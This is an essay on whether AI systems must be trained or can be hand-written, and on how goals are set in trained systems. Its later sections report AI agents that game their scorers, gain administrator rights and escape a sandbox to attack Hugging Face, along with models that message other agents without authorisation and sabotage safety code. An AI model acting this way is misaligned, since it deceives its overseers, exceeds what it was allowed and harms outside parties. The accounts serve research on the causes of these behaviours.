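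DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned to play Go from games against itself, but its tree search was still hand-written code, and it greatly improved the system's play. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 when its trained network chose moves alone, without looking ahead. With a gap of over 2,000 points, the network alone would almost never beat the full system.

Chess differs from photographs in a way that helps the programmer. The true value v of a position has an exact definition. It is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss at the end of the game, and before that

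v(position) = the largest value of −v(next position) over all legal moves

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. No computer can follow this formula to the end from most positions, so a hand-written evaluation estimates the value that the formula defines. People can also explain why a feature belongs in the evaluation. For example, a pawn with no enemy pawns in its way is valuable because it may become a queen. Nobody has even an impractically slow formula of this kind for "tabby cat".

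### Speech

Sutton's speech example is a programme that DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded from 1971 to 1976. He describes it as a contest in which statistical methods, based on hidden Markov models, beat methods based on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a series of hidden states, each of which produces sounds with certain probabilities. An algorithm fits those probabilities to recordings.

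The most successful system, Harpy, fits Sutton's lesson about search quite well, but it is a poor example of learning replacing human knowledge. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and understood about 95% of its test sentences. It searched a network of about 15,000 states, which a program had compiled from a grammar and pronunciations supplied by people. Fitted models became dominant in the following decade.

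The next big change came in 2011 and 2012. On recorded telephone conversations, a system using hidden Markov models and Gaussian mixtures got 27.4% of the words wrong. When researchers replaced the mixtures with a deep neural network trained on the same 309 hours of speech, the error rate fell to 18.5%. The older method needed 2,000 hours of speech to do about as well. As in the 2012 ImageNet contest, the gain came from learning more of the features.

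Speech recognition is similar to image recognition because nobody can say which air-pressure readings make a "b". The same word produces different readings from a child and an adult, or in a kitchen and a car. Speech is therefore independent evidence that people can't hand-write programs that recognize things from raw measurements. It is weak evidence about planning, because recognizing speech doesn't involve planning.

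### Driving

Driving requires planning and control as well as recognition, so it is the closest case to intelligent systems in general. In 2005 Stanley, a driverless car from Stanford University, won a DARPA race by covering 132 miles of desert in just under seven hours. Its builders wrote most of its software by hand, but they used examples of human driving to tune the settings that separated drivable ground from obstacles. Laser scanners helped a lot, because they measure distance directly and a car can avoid an obstacle without identifying what it is.

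Given a list of what is on the road, written rules can drive quite well. One of the best known, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets a car's acceleration from its speed v and the gap s to the car in front:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

An engineer can explain every term in this formula. Here a is the car's comfortable maximum acceleration and v₀ its desired speed. When both cars are going at the same speed, the desired gap s\* is 2 metres plus the distance covered in 1.5 seconds. Suppose a is 1 metre per second squared, v is 10 metres per second and v₀ is 15. Then s\* is 17 metres. With a gap of 34 metres the car accelerates at 0.55 metres per second squared, and with a gap of 10 metres it brakes at about 2.1.

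In 2023 Daniel Dauner and colleagues at the University of Tübingen built a planner around this formula. It simulates the next four seconds for each combination of five target speeds and three positions in the lane, and picks the one of these 15 options that scores best for safety, progress and comfort. In simulated city traffic it scored 92 or 93 out of 100, depending on whether the other cars reacted, and easily beat the learned planners it was compared with. In 2025 researchers at Apple reported better results on the same benchmark from a planner that had learned by driving 1.6 billion simulated kilometres among copies of itself. Neither planner had to recognise cars or pedestrians, because both received their positions as data.

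Self-driving car companies have also moved from written code toward training. Tesla said that version 12 of its driving software replaced more than 300,000 lines of written code with a single neural network trained on video. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, still uses a system with more separate parts, along with detailed maps and laser scanners, but it has also trained more of those parts. Its researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, its taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same miles. Neither company publishes its planning code, so outsiders can't say how much of it people still write.

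### The design that remains

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built the ACRONYM vision system in the 1970s, replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He objects that learned systems have moved human work without removing it. People still design the convolution, the rest of the architecture and the training method, and they put their knowledge into the labels. In his view, creating a training set that teaches a network to allow for coloured light builds in knowledge just as much as writing a step that corrects the colours.

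Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), extends this to the three great successes of learning: speech, image labelling and language models. In each, he argues, engineers wrote a front end that gives the network the right data in the right form. Speech systems typically cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and measure the strength of different frequencies in each frame. Many space the frequencies on the mel scale, which follows human hearing:

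m = 2,595 · log₁₀(1 + f / 700)

where f is the frequency in hertz. The step from 100 to 200 hertz covers 133 mels, but the step from 5,000 to 5,100 covers only 20. The front end therefore keeps fine detail where the ear does and discards much of the rest.

Researchers have tested whether networks need these front ends by taking them away. In 2015 Tara Sainath and colleagues at Google trained a speech recogniser directly on the sound wave, and with 2,000 hours of speech it matched one that used mel frequencies. In 2020 another Google group replaced convolution with a network that cuts a picture into squares and learns how they relate, though it still applies the same weights to every square. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, but better when trained on 300 million pictures. Language models usually receive text as tokens, short pieces such as "fish"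 or "ing" that an algorithm chooses because they occur often. In 2024 Meta trained a model that reads single bytes instead, and it matched one that uses tokens.

So front ends of this kind reduce the data and computation a network needs, sometimes greatly, but a network with enough of both can often learn a substitute. This weakens Brooks's claim that the successes relied on these front ends. His wider point still holds, because people also designed all the replacement networks.

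Brooks's essay is mainly about hands. Companies are training humanoid robots on videos of people doing tasks, and Brooks thinks the videos leave out the most important information, which is touch. In an experiment he describes, a woman took seven seconds to pick up and light a match, and four times as long after an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors in its hairless skin. People have recorded sound and pictures for over a century, but there is no comparable way to record and replay touch. Brooks therefore expects the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Scientific American compares his forecast with that of Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who called it "a few-years-away problem" in 2025.

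Neither forecast bears much on whether people can program dexterity by hand, and Brooks's own history gives little reason to think they can. He reports that robotics researchers have worked on manipulation for over 65 years, largely with mathematics and geometry, without producing anything like human dexterity. He proposes a different kind of training, with better data and a better choice of what to learn.

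The psychologist Gary Marcus defends built-in structure more directly. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) treats a mind as the product of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing information, innate knowledge, and experience. DeepMind had said that AlphaGo Zero started as a blank slate. Marcus replies that its programmers had supplied the rules of Go, the layout of the board, convolution, tree search and a way of using the board's symmetries. They left the symmetries out of the chess version because a rotated chess position is a different position, and that choice also required knowledge of the games.

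In 2019, DeepMind removed one of these hand-written parts. Its program MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves without being given the rules, and matched the earlier program at chess. It still used a hand-written tree search, which received the list of legal moves at its starting position. Marcus calls such programs hybrids and likes them for that reason, so he accepts that some parts must be learned but rejects the idea that all of them should be.

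### What animals are born with

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animals owe much of their behaviour to their genes. He points out that a colt walks within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Some species of deer mice dig long, complicated burrows while close relatives dig simple ones, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig like their biological parents. An image classifier may need ten million labelled examples. To get that many, a child would have to ask a question every second for about four months without sleeping, so children must come to recognise objects in some other way.

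But evolution is itself a search, and nobody designed a spider's wiring. Zador says much the same, and suggests that "supervised evolution" would describe the training of networks about as well as "supervised learning" does. On this view, training a network is comparable to evolution and an animal's lifetime of learning combined. His evidence therefore counts against starting every machine blank, but it doesn't suggest that people could write what animals are born with.

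Two parts of the objection remain. The first is that the result of the search must be compact. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 0.75 gigabytes. Listing the connections of 100 billion neurons with a thousand synapses each, at 37 bits per connection, would take about 600,000 times as much space. The genome must therefore contain general rules for wiring, and people might discover some of these and write them into networks, as they did with convolution. But being short does not make the remaining rules easy to write. The compressed SqueezeNet is far shorter than the genome, and nobody could have written it by hand.

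Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, built a working model of the idea. A small network stood in for the genome and calculated the strength of the connection between any two neurons in a larger network from their labels. With about 2,000 numbers, it set the 600,000 weights of a digit classifier that got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the figures were 76% and 89%. The large network's ability was innate, but the researchers had trained the small one by gradient descent over many rounds on the same pictures.

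The same study also gives a reason for caution about general ability. A network that started from a genome fitted to digits learned to recognize pictures of clothes slightly more slowly than one that started at random. What the search builds in depends on the tasks it was given, in both animals and machines.

In 2019 Zador wrote that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning, but language models are now well beyond that level. His examples of building a nest and loading a dishwasher are less outdated.

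### Sutton against language models

People scaled up one general method until language models could write essays and code. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton disputes, at least in part, that this makes them the best example of the bitter lesson. He thinks that a language model learns to imitate what people say rather than learning what happens in the world. It has no goal beyond predicting text, so nothing makes one answer right and another wrong, and its weights do not change when someone responds in an unexpected way. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake language models, as systems with less human knowledge in them have overtaken others before.

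Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that a model had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad after further training on problems with checkable answers. Such training gives a model a goal and a standard of correctness. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because working out the consequences of known rules is like planning, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned." Sutton's description fits a model that has had only the first stage of training, on ordinary text, better than it fits a finished model.

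In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a later interview with Sutton and his former student, Sutton calls language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they use enormous amounts of computation but depend on a finite supply of human writing. He also says that prior knowledge and learning don't conflict in principle, but that researchers attached to their knowledge have tended to neglect learning. Javed adds that simulated driving data still needs engineers to build and correct the simulator, which is very close to Brooks's complaint. Brooks takes such work as a sign that people can't be removed from the process, while Sutton and Javed want machines that don't need it.

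None of them proposes to write down the knowledge by hand. The largest attempt to do so is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give computers common sense. After more than a thousand person-years of work, it contained over 20 million statements. Companies and governments have used it, but it was never nearly as good as a language model at open conversation. Because people worked on Cyc so much and for so long, it is stronger evidence than the early vision projects that common sense is hard to write down. Coding agents could now add statements much faster, but they would draw on what they had learned from text.

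### Which parts can be written

Sutton's remark about mathematics suggests that when people already know the rules that govern a problem, they can write a program that works out the consequences. But if the program needs facts about the world, somebody must either state them or let the program learn them.

Route planning can be programmed by hand. In 1959 Edsger Dijkstra published a method that repeatedly picks the place nearest the start that it hasn't yet handled and extends the route from there. No road has a negative length, so a detour through a place farther from the start would be longer, and the route to each place is already the shortest when the method picks that place. The proof holds for every map, but the map has to come from surveyors or sensors.

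Combining measurements can also have an explicit solution. Suppose a satellite receiver puts a robot 10 metres along a corridor with an error variance of 4, and its wheel sensors say 12 metres with a variance of 1. Weighting each reading by one over its variance gives

(10/4 + 12/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = 11.6 metres

An engineer can measure the errors of two sensors and weight each reading by the inverse of its error variance. If the errors are independent and average zero, no other weighted average has a smaller expected squared error. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton said that learning works better when a task combines many noisy cues, but this example shows that noisy cues can be combined by a hand-written rule. A person can't write such a rule for image cues like ears, fur and cushions because nobody knows what all the cues are or how their errors depend on each other.

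| Part of a system | Basis for a written solution | Where learned versions have done better |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects and words | None that works on raw measurements | Photographs, speech |
| Finding a route on a map | Proven search methods | Little need |
| Arithmetic and logic | Exact rules | None |
| Control of motors | Equations of motion, where people know them | Drone racing, walking on rough ground |
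| Judging a chess position | Human knowledge, tested by playing | Chess since 2020 |
| Choosing a path through traffic | Rules for gaps and speeds, tested in simulation | Simulated traffic since 2025 |
| Handling varied objects | Geometry of grasps, with poor results | Folding cloth |

Knowing the equations does not guarantee that a written solution will be best. In 2023 Yunlong Song and colleagues in Zurich compared written and learned controllers on racing drones, whose physics is well understood. The learned controller was faster than one that computed its movements from the equations, and beat champion pilots. They thought the learned controller did better because it was optimised directly for progress through the gates, while the written one was optimised to follow a planned path as closely as possible. The four-legged robot controller that Codex wrote suggests that written control can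 still improve, at least in simulation.

Many robots combine learned perception with a hand-written planner, but information can be lost between the two. A planner that receives "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead, walking at 1 metre per second" can apply its rules, but it can't respond to the fact that the pedestrian is a child watching a ball roll into the road. An engineer can add an entry to the description for that, and another for a driver who waves the car on. Every entry needs a name and a definition, though, which brings back the problem of describing what people see. A single trained network can keep this information by passing thousands of unnamed numbers from one stage to the next, but then an engineer has no named entries to check between the stages.

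The argument from AlexNet therefore applies to recognition, and probably to the everyday knowledge and dexterity that people also cannot put into words. It doesn't apply to working out consequences from known rules. A robot that works well in an ordinary street will contain learned parts, but its designers can still choose whether to train its planner or write it by hand.

### Impossible, too expensive or merely worse

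People who call training the only practical route may mean any of three things, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

People who say intelligent systems must be trained may mean that writing one by hand is impossible. Nobody has shown this for any of the tasks discussed here. Chess programs are a counterexample for one task that many people once thought required human intuition. Some trained networks that recognise photographs are small, so short programs for that task exist.

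They may mean that writing such systems by hand would take too many resources. This fits photographs, speech and common sense, where long and serious attempts fell far short. But learning takes resources too. Brooks wants to count all the human ingenuity, money and energy that a solution needs, and noted in 2019 that the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain. Learning is still the more successful method for recognition, because companies have supplied those resources and got systems that work, while no one has yet produced a hand-written alternative at any budget. This could change if AI systems made it cheap to write and maintain code.

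Or they may mean that a written system would lose to a learned one. Stockfish's developers deleted its written evaluation for this reason, although it was excellent, and the same may be happening to written planners for cars. Which kind of system wins depends on what customers and regulators reward. Chess developers want wins and have no reason to keep a weaker evaluation because people can read it. But authorities that certify airliner software expect the makers of its most critical parts to trace the code back to written requirements, and manufacturers accept the expense because they can't sell the aircraft otherwise. A city could make a similar demand of the planner in a delivery robot, though the robot would probably be slower, but it could not usefully demand the same of the part that recognises the child.

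## How are goals set in a system that is trained?

A route planner that uses Dijkstra's algorithm stores its destination as a value in the program, and changing that value sends a robot somewhere else. A trained network doesn't store its goal this way. The PyTorch copy of AlexNet consists of a description of its layers and 61 million weights. The formula for the loss, which made correct labels the aim of training, is only in the training program.

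A goal typed into a language model, such as a request to summarize a report, is an input, as a photograph is for AlexNet. The weights determine how the model responds. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with a list of similar questions, because web pages often contain such lists. Developers have to train it to do what the user asked, refuse some requests, and keep to limits that the user didn't mention.

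A system's goal here means the outcome its behaviour tends to bring about across different situations, whether or not anything inside the network represents that outcome. Developers can influence this goal with examples to imitate, a written reward function, a reward model fitted to human judgements, or written principles that other models apply. Most leading language models are now trained with some version of all four.

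### Examples to imitate

Language models spend most of their training predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. The loss is the same as AlexNet's, −log p, except that the next piece of text replaces the label. Developers then usually train the model on a much smaller set of good answers. For InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, this set had answers to about 13,000 prompts.

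Examples specify a goal only indirectly. Suppose the people who wrote the example answers declined to explain how to build a bomb. A network could fit those answers by refusing requests that would probably lead to harm, anything about explosives, or anything containing the word "bomb". The network also copies the writers' faults, so if they sometimes bluffed about facts they didn't know, it learns to bluff.

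For some tasks nobody can supply an example at all. A person can't show a one-legged robot how to do a somersault.

### A written reward function

In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, a reward function scores the result, and an algorithm makes actions that scored well more likely. In its simplest form, the algorithm changes each weight by

w ← w + ε · R · ∂(ln p)/∂w

where ε is the learning rate, p is the probability that the system gave to the action it took, and R is how far the reward exceeded the average. The reward function can be ordinary code that people wrote and understand. Its only effect on the network is through R, a number that sets the size and direction of a step. Once training stops, nobody has to run the reward function again. In the brain-like systems that Byrnes describes, which would go on learning, it would keep running.

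Written reward functions work best when a program can check the result. Developers reward language models for reaching the known answer to a mathematics problem, or for writing code that passes tests. The standard tasks for simulated robots have rewards calculated from distances, positions and speeds. But a robot that cleans tables needs a reward function that works from its sensor readings, and nobody knows how to define "clean" in terms of those readings without a trained classifier.

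### The backflip

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, let people judge behaviour that they could recognise but not describe. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. A simulated robot practised, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its network to increase the reward predicted by a second network, the reward model.
2. A program picked pairs of video clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long. A person said which was better, or that they were equally good, or that no comparison was possible.
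3. Training adjusted the reward model to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model gives a number to every moment of a clip. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two clips, then the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, P is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, in which case the training step lowers the first clip's total and raises the second's. P is the logistic function of the difference between the totals, the same function that gave the two-pixel classifier its output. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers P from 0.73 to 0.71.

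The researchers taught a one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips by answering about 900 of these questions themselves, in less than an hour. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and do it again. Each question had four possible answers, so the 900 answers conveyed at most 1,800 bits, or 225 bytes. The robot got the rest of its skill from practice in the simulator.

It was evidently possible to write a reward function for the backflip by hand, although Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to do so. OpenAI reported in the same year that its researchers had written one in two hours, and that the resulting backflip was less elegant than the one trained from human judgments. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) also used a handcrafted backflip reward as one of its baselines. So the experiment is better evidence that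 judging is quick and gives good results than that the reward function could not be written by hand.

The form of the reward model limits which goals it can express. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a Hopper robot that learned double backflips from 300 comparisons, using a reward model that took the preceding movements into account. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed at this task, because a single moment doesn't show how many times the robot has already turned.

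On eight standard robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the tasks' own written reward functions. For a four-legged robot, the human comparisons worked better than 700 comparisons that a program generated from the written reward. The contractors who made the human comparisons were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this turned out to be more useful than the written reward's bonus for staying upright. Results on Atari games were mixed. In Q\*bert, an agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

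Christiano and colleagues also had to keep the simulator from revealing the goal in other ways. It normally ended an attempt when the robot fell over, which would have given the learning algorithm evidence that falling was bad, so they removed that rule. They also dropped the usual penalty for large forces, because people watching a video can't see forces, and a reward model fitted to their judgements can be expected to cover only what they can perceive.

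For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked written answers in place of clips. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. While training against the reward model, OpenAI also penalised answers that had become much more likely than they were after the imitation stage:

score = r − β · ln(p / p₀)

Here r is the reward model's output, p₀ and p are the answer's probabilities before and after, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and an answer has become 1,000 times as likely, it loses 0.69 points. The penalty keeps the model close to the human-written examples unless moving away raises r enough to outweigh it.

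### Constitutions and model specifications

In 2022 Anthropic began to replace some of the human judges with a language model that compared answers using a list of written principles, a method called Constitutional AI. The list has since become a long document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude. The edition of 21 January 2026 credits several Claude models among its authors.

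The constitution enters training through data. According to Anthropic, Claude uses it to write material that helps later models learn the document, conversations where it might be relevant, and answers that agree with it. Claude also uses it to rank possible answers. Suppose Claude is working from a passage against undermining human oversight. It might write a scene in which an agent could finish sooner by turning off logging, then write several continuations and rank them. Training on the best continuation is imitation, and training a reward model on the ranking works as it did in the backflip example.

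OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in May 2024 and revised several times since. The versions from late 2025 rank instructions by authority. Rules that nobody may override come first, then instructions from OpenAI, from the developer whose product uses the model, and from the user, and finally defaults that anyone can change. These versions also state that the model should not pursue goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown or collecting computing power and credentials for their own sake.

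OpenAI originally intended the Model Spec as a guide for the people who produce and label its training data. In December 2024 it described a more direct method, deliberative alignment, for teaching its models written safety rules. A model receives requests along with the relevant rules, reasons about the rules in writing, and answers. A second model that also has the rules scores the answers. OpenAI then trains the model on the best answers with the rules removed from the requests, so the model has to recall them. After that, it uses reinforcement learning, with scores from the second model as part of the reward.

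The text of either document affects which examples and scores the training algorithm receives, but nothing in the finished network guarantees that it will follow that text. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution*, an essay by a critic who wants AI systems to accept correction from their makers, calls this strategy a bet on generalisation. The critic points out that the constitution describes Anthropic as "asking" Claude to put safety ahead of its other values. The critic takes this as a sign that Anthropic has no precise way to specify the property it wants, since it would hardly need to ask if it could set that property in code.

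### Different goals that fit the same training

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and his colleagues used a game called CoinRun to show how training can produce a goal that nobody intended, even with a correct reward function. In CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the trained agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully, so its abilities had carried over to the new levels, but it appeared to be trying to reach the end of the level instead of the coin. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation.

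A system with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose its probability p of going right is the logistic function of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, as in the two-pixel classifier. The input x₁ is 0.2 if the coin is to the right and −0.2 if it is to the left. These values are small because a coin covers few pixels. The input x₂ is 1 whenever the level continues to the right. Both weights start at 0, so p is 0.5. The character happens to go right and gets the coin, so R is 1. With a learning rate of 1, each weight changes by (1 − p) times its input, which makes w₁ 0.1 and w₂ 0.5. The probability of going right is now 0.63 if the coin is to the right and 0.62 if it is to the left. The reward was for getting the coin, but the step increased both weights, and it increased the weight for the open path more because that input was larger.

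Langosco and colleagues found that the agent ignored the coin much less often if a few per cent of the training levels had it in random places. This remedy takes little effort, but the designer has to notice beforehand that "get the coin" and "go to the end" are different goals that the training levels don't distinguish. That is easy in a game with one coin, but harder with a language model, because its training data don't distinguish a great many such pairs of goals.

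In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them. Afterwards the model gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. In a second version of the data, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's answers were the same, but the model trained on them did not become hostile. The same answers therefore fit at least two kinds of assistant, one that writes insecure code and one that harms its users, and the user's request affected which kind the training reinforced.

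OpenAI reported a possible case from its own training in August 2026. It trains its models to divide up work and exchange messages through a collaboration tool. During training, some agents left notes for each other in shared storage even when the tool was switched off. OpenAI believes this grew out of the training with the tool, where it helps to work with other agents. In the training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI's causal claim is weaker than that of Langosco's group, because OpenAI inferred the cause from training records, whereas Langosco's group moved the coin and could see the effect.

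### Learning to satisfy the scorer

In CoinRun the reward function measured the right thing. Reward functions often measure a proxy instead, a quantity that usually correlates with what the designers want, and the system raises the proxy without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, in 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and hitting other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players without ever finishing the race.

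A reward model doesn't remove the problem, because it is also a proxy. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model for the game of Pong captured only part of the aim. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. Asking people for new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed largely prevented this. In another of OpenAI's early experiments, a simulated robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. More comparisons would not have helped unless the judges could also see the hand from a second camera.

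The same thing happened in a product with hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people and agree with almost anything they said. It withdrew the update within days. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the reward that limited flattery.

More capable agents can gain access to the scorer itself. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library, and could only send inputs to the original and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw that let it write files to the place where the original was stored, and used it to obtain the program and copy it exactly. This earned a positive reward, so the training algorithm made such behaviour more likely. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, though the page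 had no control for setting it. The agent discovered that its browser ran with full administrator rights, gave itself the same rights and changed the time directly, which also earned a reward.

OpenAI reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that such cheating became more common over the training runs. Most cases were less dramatic, such as looking up an answer on a public website. The company notes that a shortcut is often what a user wants, so it is hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from cheating during training.

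Learning to reward hack can also change a model's behaviour on other tasks. In an experiment reported in November 2025, Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat. It also tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project in 12% of tests, though the training had not rewarded sabotage. When Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but its other bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. As with the insecure code, the effect depended on what the rewarded action implied in its context.

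### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to test how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent must use a particular security flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's agents broke out of the closed environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model that also took part.

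Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used in the way the task required. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised from folder names in a shared software store. OpenAI says the agents were looking to cheat by finding solutions online, and classes this as reward hacking.

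Two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined the records independently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a somewhat different account of the motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they wrote that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

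METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
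| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. So OpenAI's and METR's accounts differ more in emphasis than in substance. In both, the agents were trying to pass the test in ways OpenAI had not intended.

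The agents also recognised this. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and METR found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its task. Ethical objections only occasionally changed what the agents did, and none of the agents tried to alert a human. In one case, an agent with access to stolen email credentials asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

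Many agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn something about the scorer. Some of these volunteers were already unlikely to pass, so they had less to lose, but others wrote that they were giving up a real chance of passing. A tendency to help other agents fits this behaviour better than the goal of maximising their own scores, and OpenAI's account of the collaboration training suggests one possible source of that tendency.

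Less is known about where the behaviour came from than about what the agents did. METR did not investigate how it arose in training. OpenAI found earlier, increasingly frequent examples of similar cheating that had earned rewards, but it has not reported training the same model without those rewards to see whether the attack would still have happened. The evidence about the agents' motives comes mostly from their written reasoning, which may not reflect everything that drove their actions.

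In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its ordinary products. The weights were the same, so training had produced something that depended more on context than a single fixed goal would.

### Why training often works anyway

The goals a system is likely to end up with depend on which networks training tends to find among the many that would pass the same tests. Training seems to favor simple ones, which narrows the range. Many people conclude from cases like these that training could produce almost any goal, because so many different networks would pass. As it stands, that argument would also imply that AlexNet could give almost any answer on new pictures, yet training reliably finds weights that work on them. Nora Belrose and Quintin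 Pope made this objection in 2024 to the claim that deceptive goals are likely because there are so many of them.

A language model also starts from human writing, in which people discuss honesty, cheating and harm at length, so fine-tuning only needs to select among patterns of behaviour the model has already learned. The success of Constitutional AI, which uses a language model to rate another model's answers, supports this. As *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* points out, it is hard to see how those ratings could be useful if the model didn't really grasp what people value.

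The essay also argues that a model might do better than the people it learned from. Suppose that good moral judgement consists of answering 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and that each person has a 10% chance of getting each question wrong, independently of their other answers and of everyone else's. Only about one person in 38,000 would get them all right. But a majority vote of three people would be wrong on only 2.8% of the questions on average, and larger groups would do better. A model trained on the writing of millions of people could approximate such a vote.

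The word "independently" is the weak point, because people who rate answers share some errors, such as favouring answers that agree with them. Collecting more thumbs-up ratings doesn't remove an error that most users make. The essay's author also doubts that a model that agrees with people on ordinary cases would still agree with them under a powerful search for whatever the model rates most highly, since the search would favour cases where the model's idea of good differs from people's. The author admits that human preferences might also fail under such a search.

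A preference for simple programs doesn't clearly favour the intended goal either. In the game CoinRun, "go right" is at least as simple as "get the coin". For an agent trained on thousands of different tasks, "pass the check" is one short rule that covers them all, while "do what the user meant, within the limits the user would set" involves much more. But a model that already has a good idea of what users mean from reading so much of their writing may need only a small change to act on it. Nobody can yet calculate which of these goals is simpler for a given network.

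So the evidence has to come from behaviour, and it depends heavily on where people look. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, and about 1,200 of them, at most 6%, used the message board. That low share is weak evidence that training mostly works, because many of the other agents had tasks they could solve honestly or never came across the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. Ordinary tasks reward solving the task and satisfying the scorer together. The impossible tasks separated the two by accident, as Langosco and colleagues did on purpose when they moved the coin.

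Developers could build such cases and track the results throughout training. If models kept reporting that an impossible task was impossible, in settings they hadn't been trained on and didn't recognise as tests, this would be good evidence that the intended goal had generalised. Evidence against this would be honest reports disappearing whenever the setting changed, or training against known forms of cheating only making the remaining forms harder to spot.

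## Could the goals be written by hand while the perception is learned?

Developers mostly find out which goal a trained network has learned by watching what it does. An engineer who doesn't want to depend on that could write the goal as ordinary code and train only the parts that recognise things. The Tübingen planner for self-driving cars came close to this. Its score was written by hand, and a simulator supplied the positions of cars and pedestrians. On a real street, a trained network would have to supply those positions.

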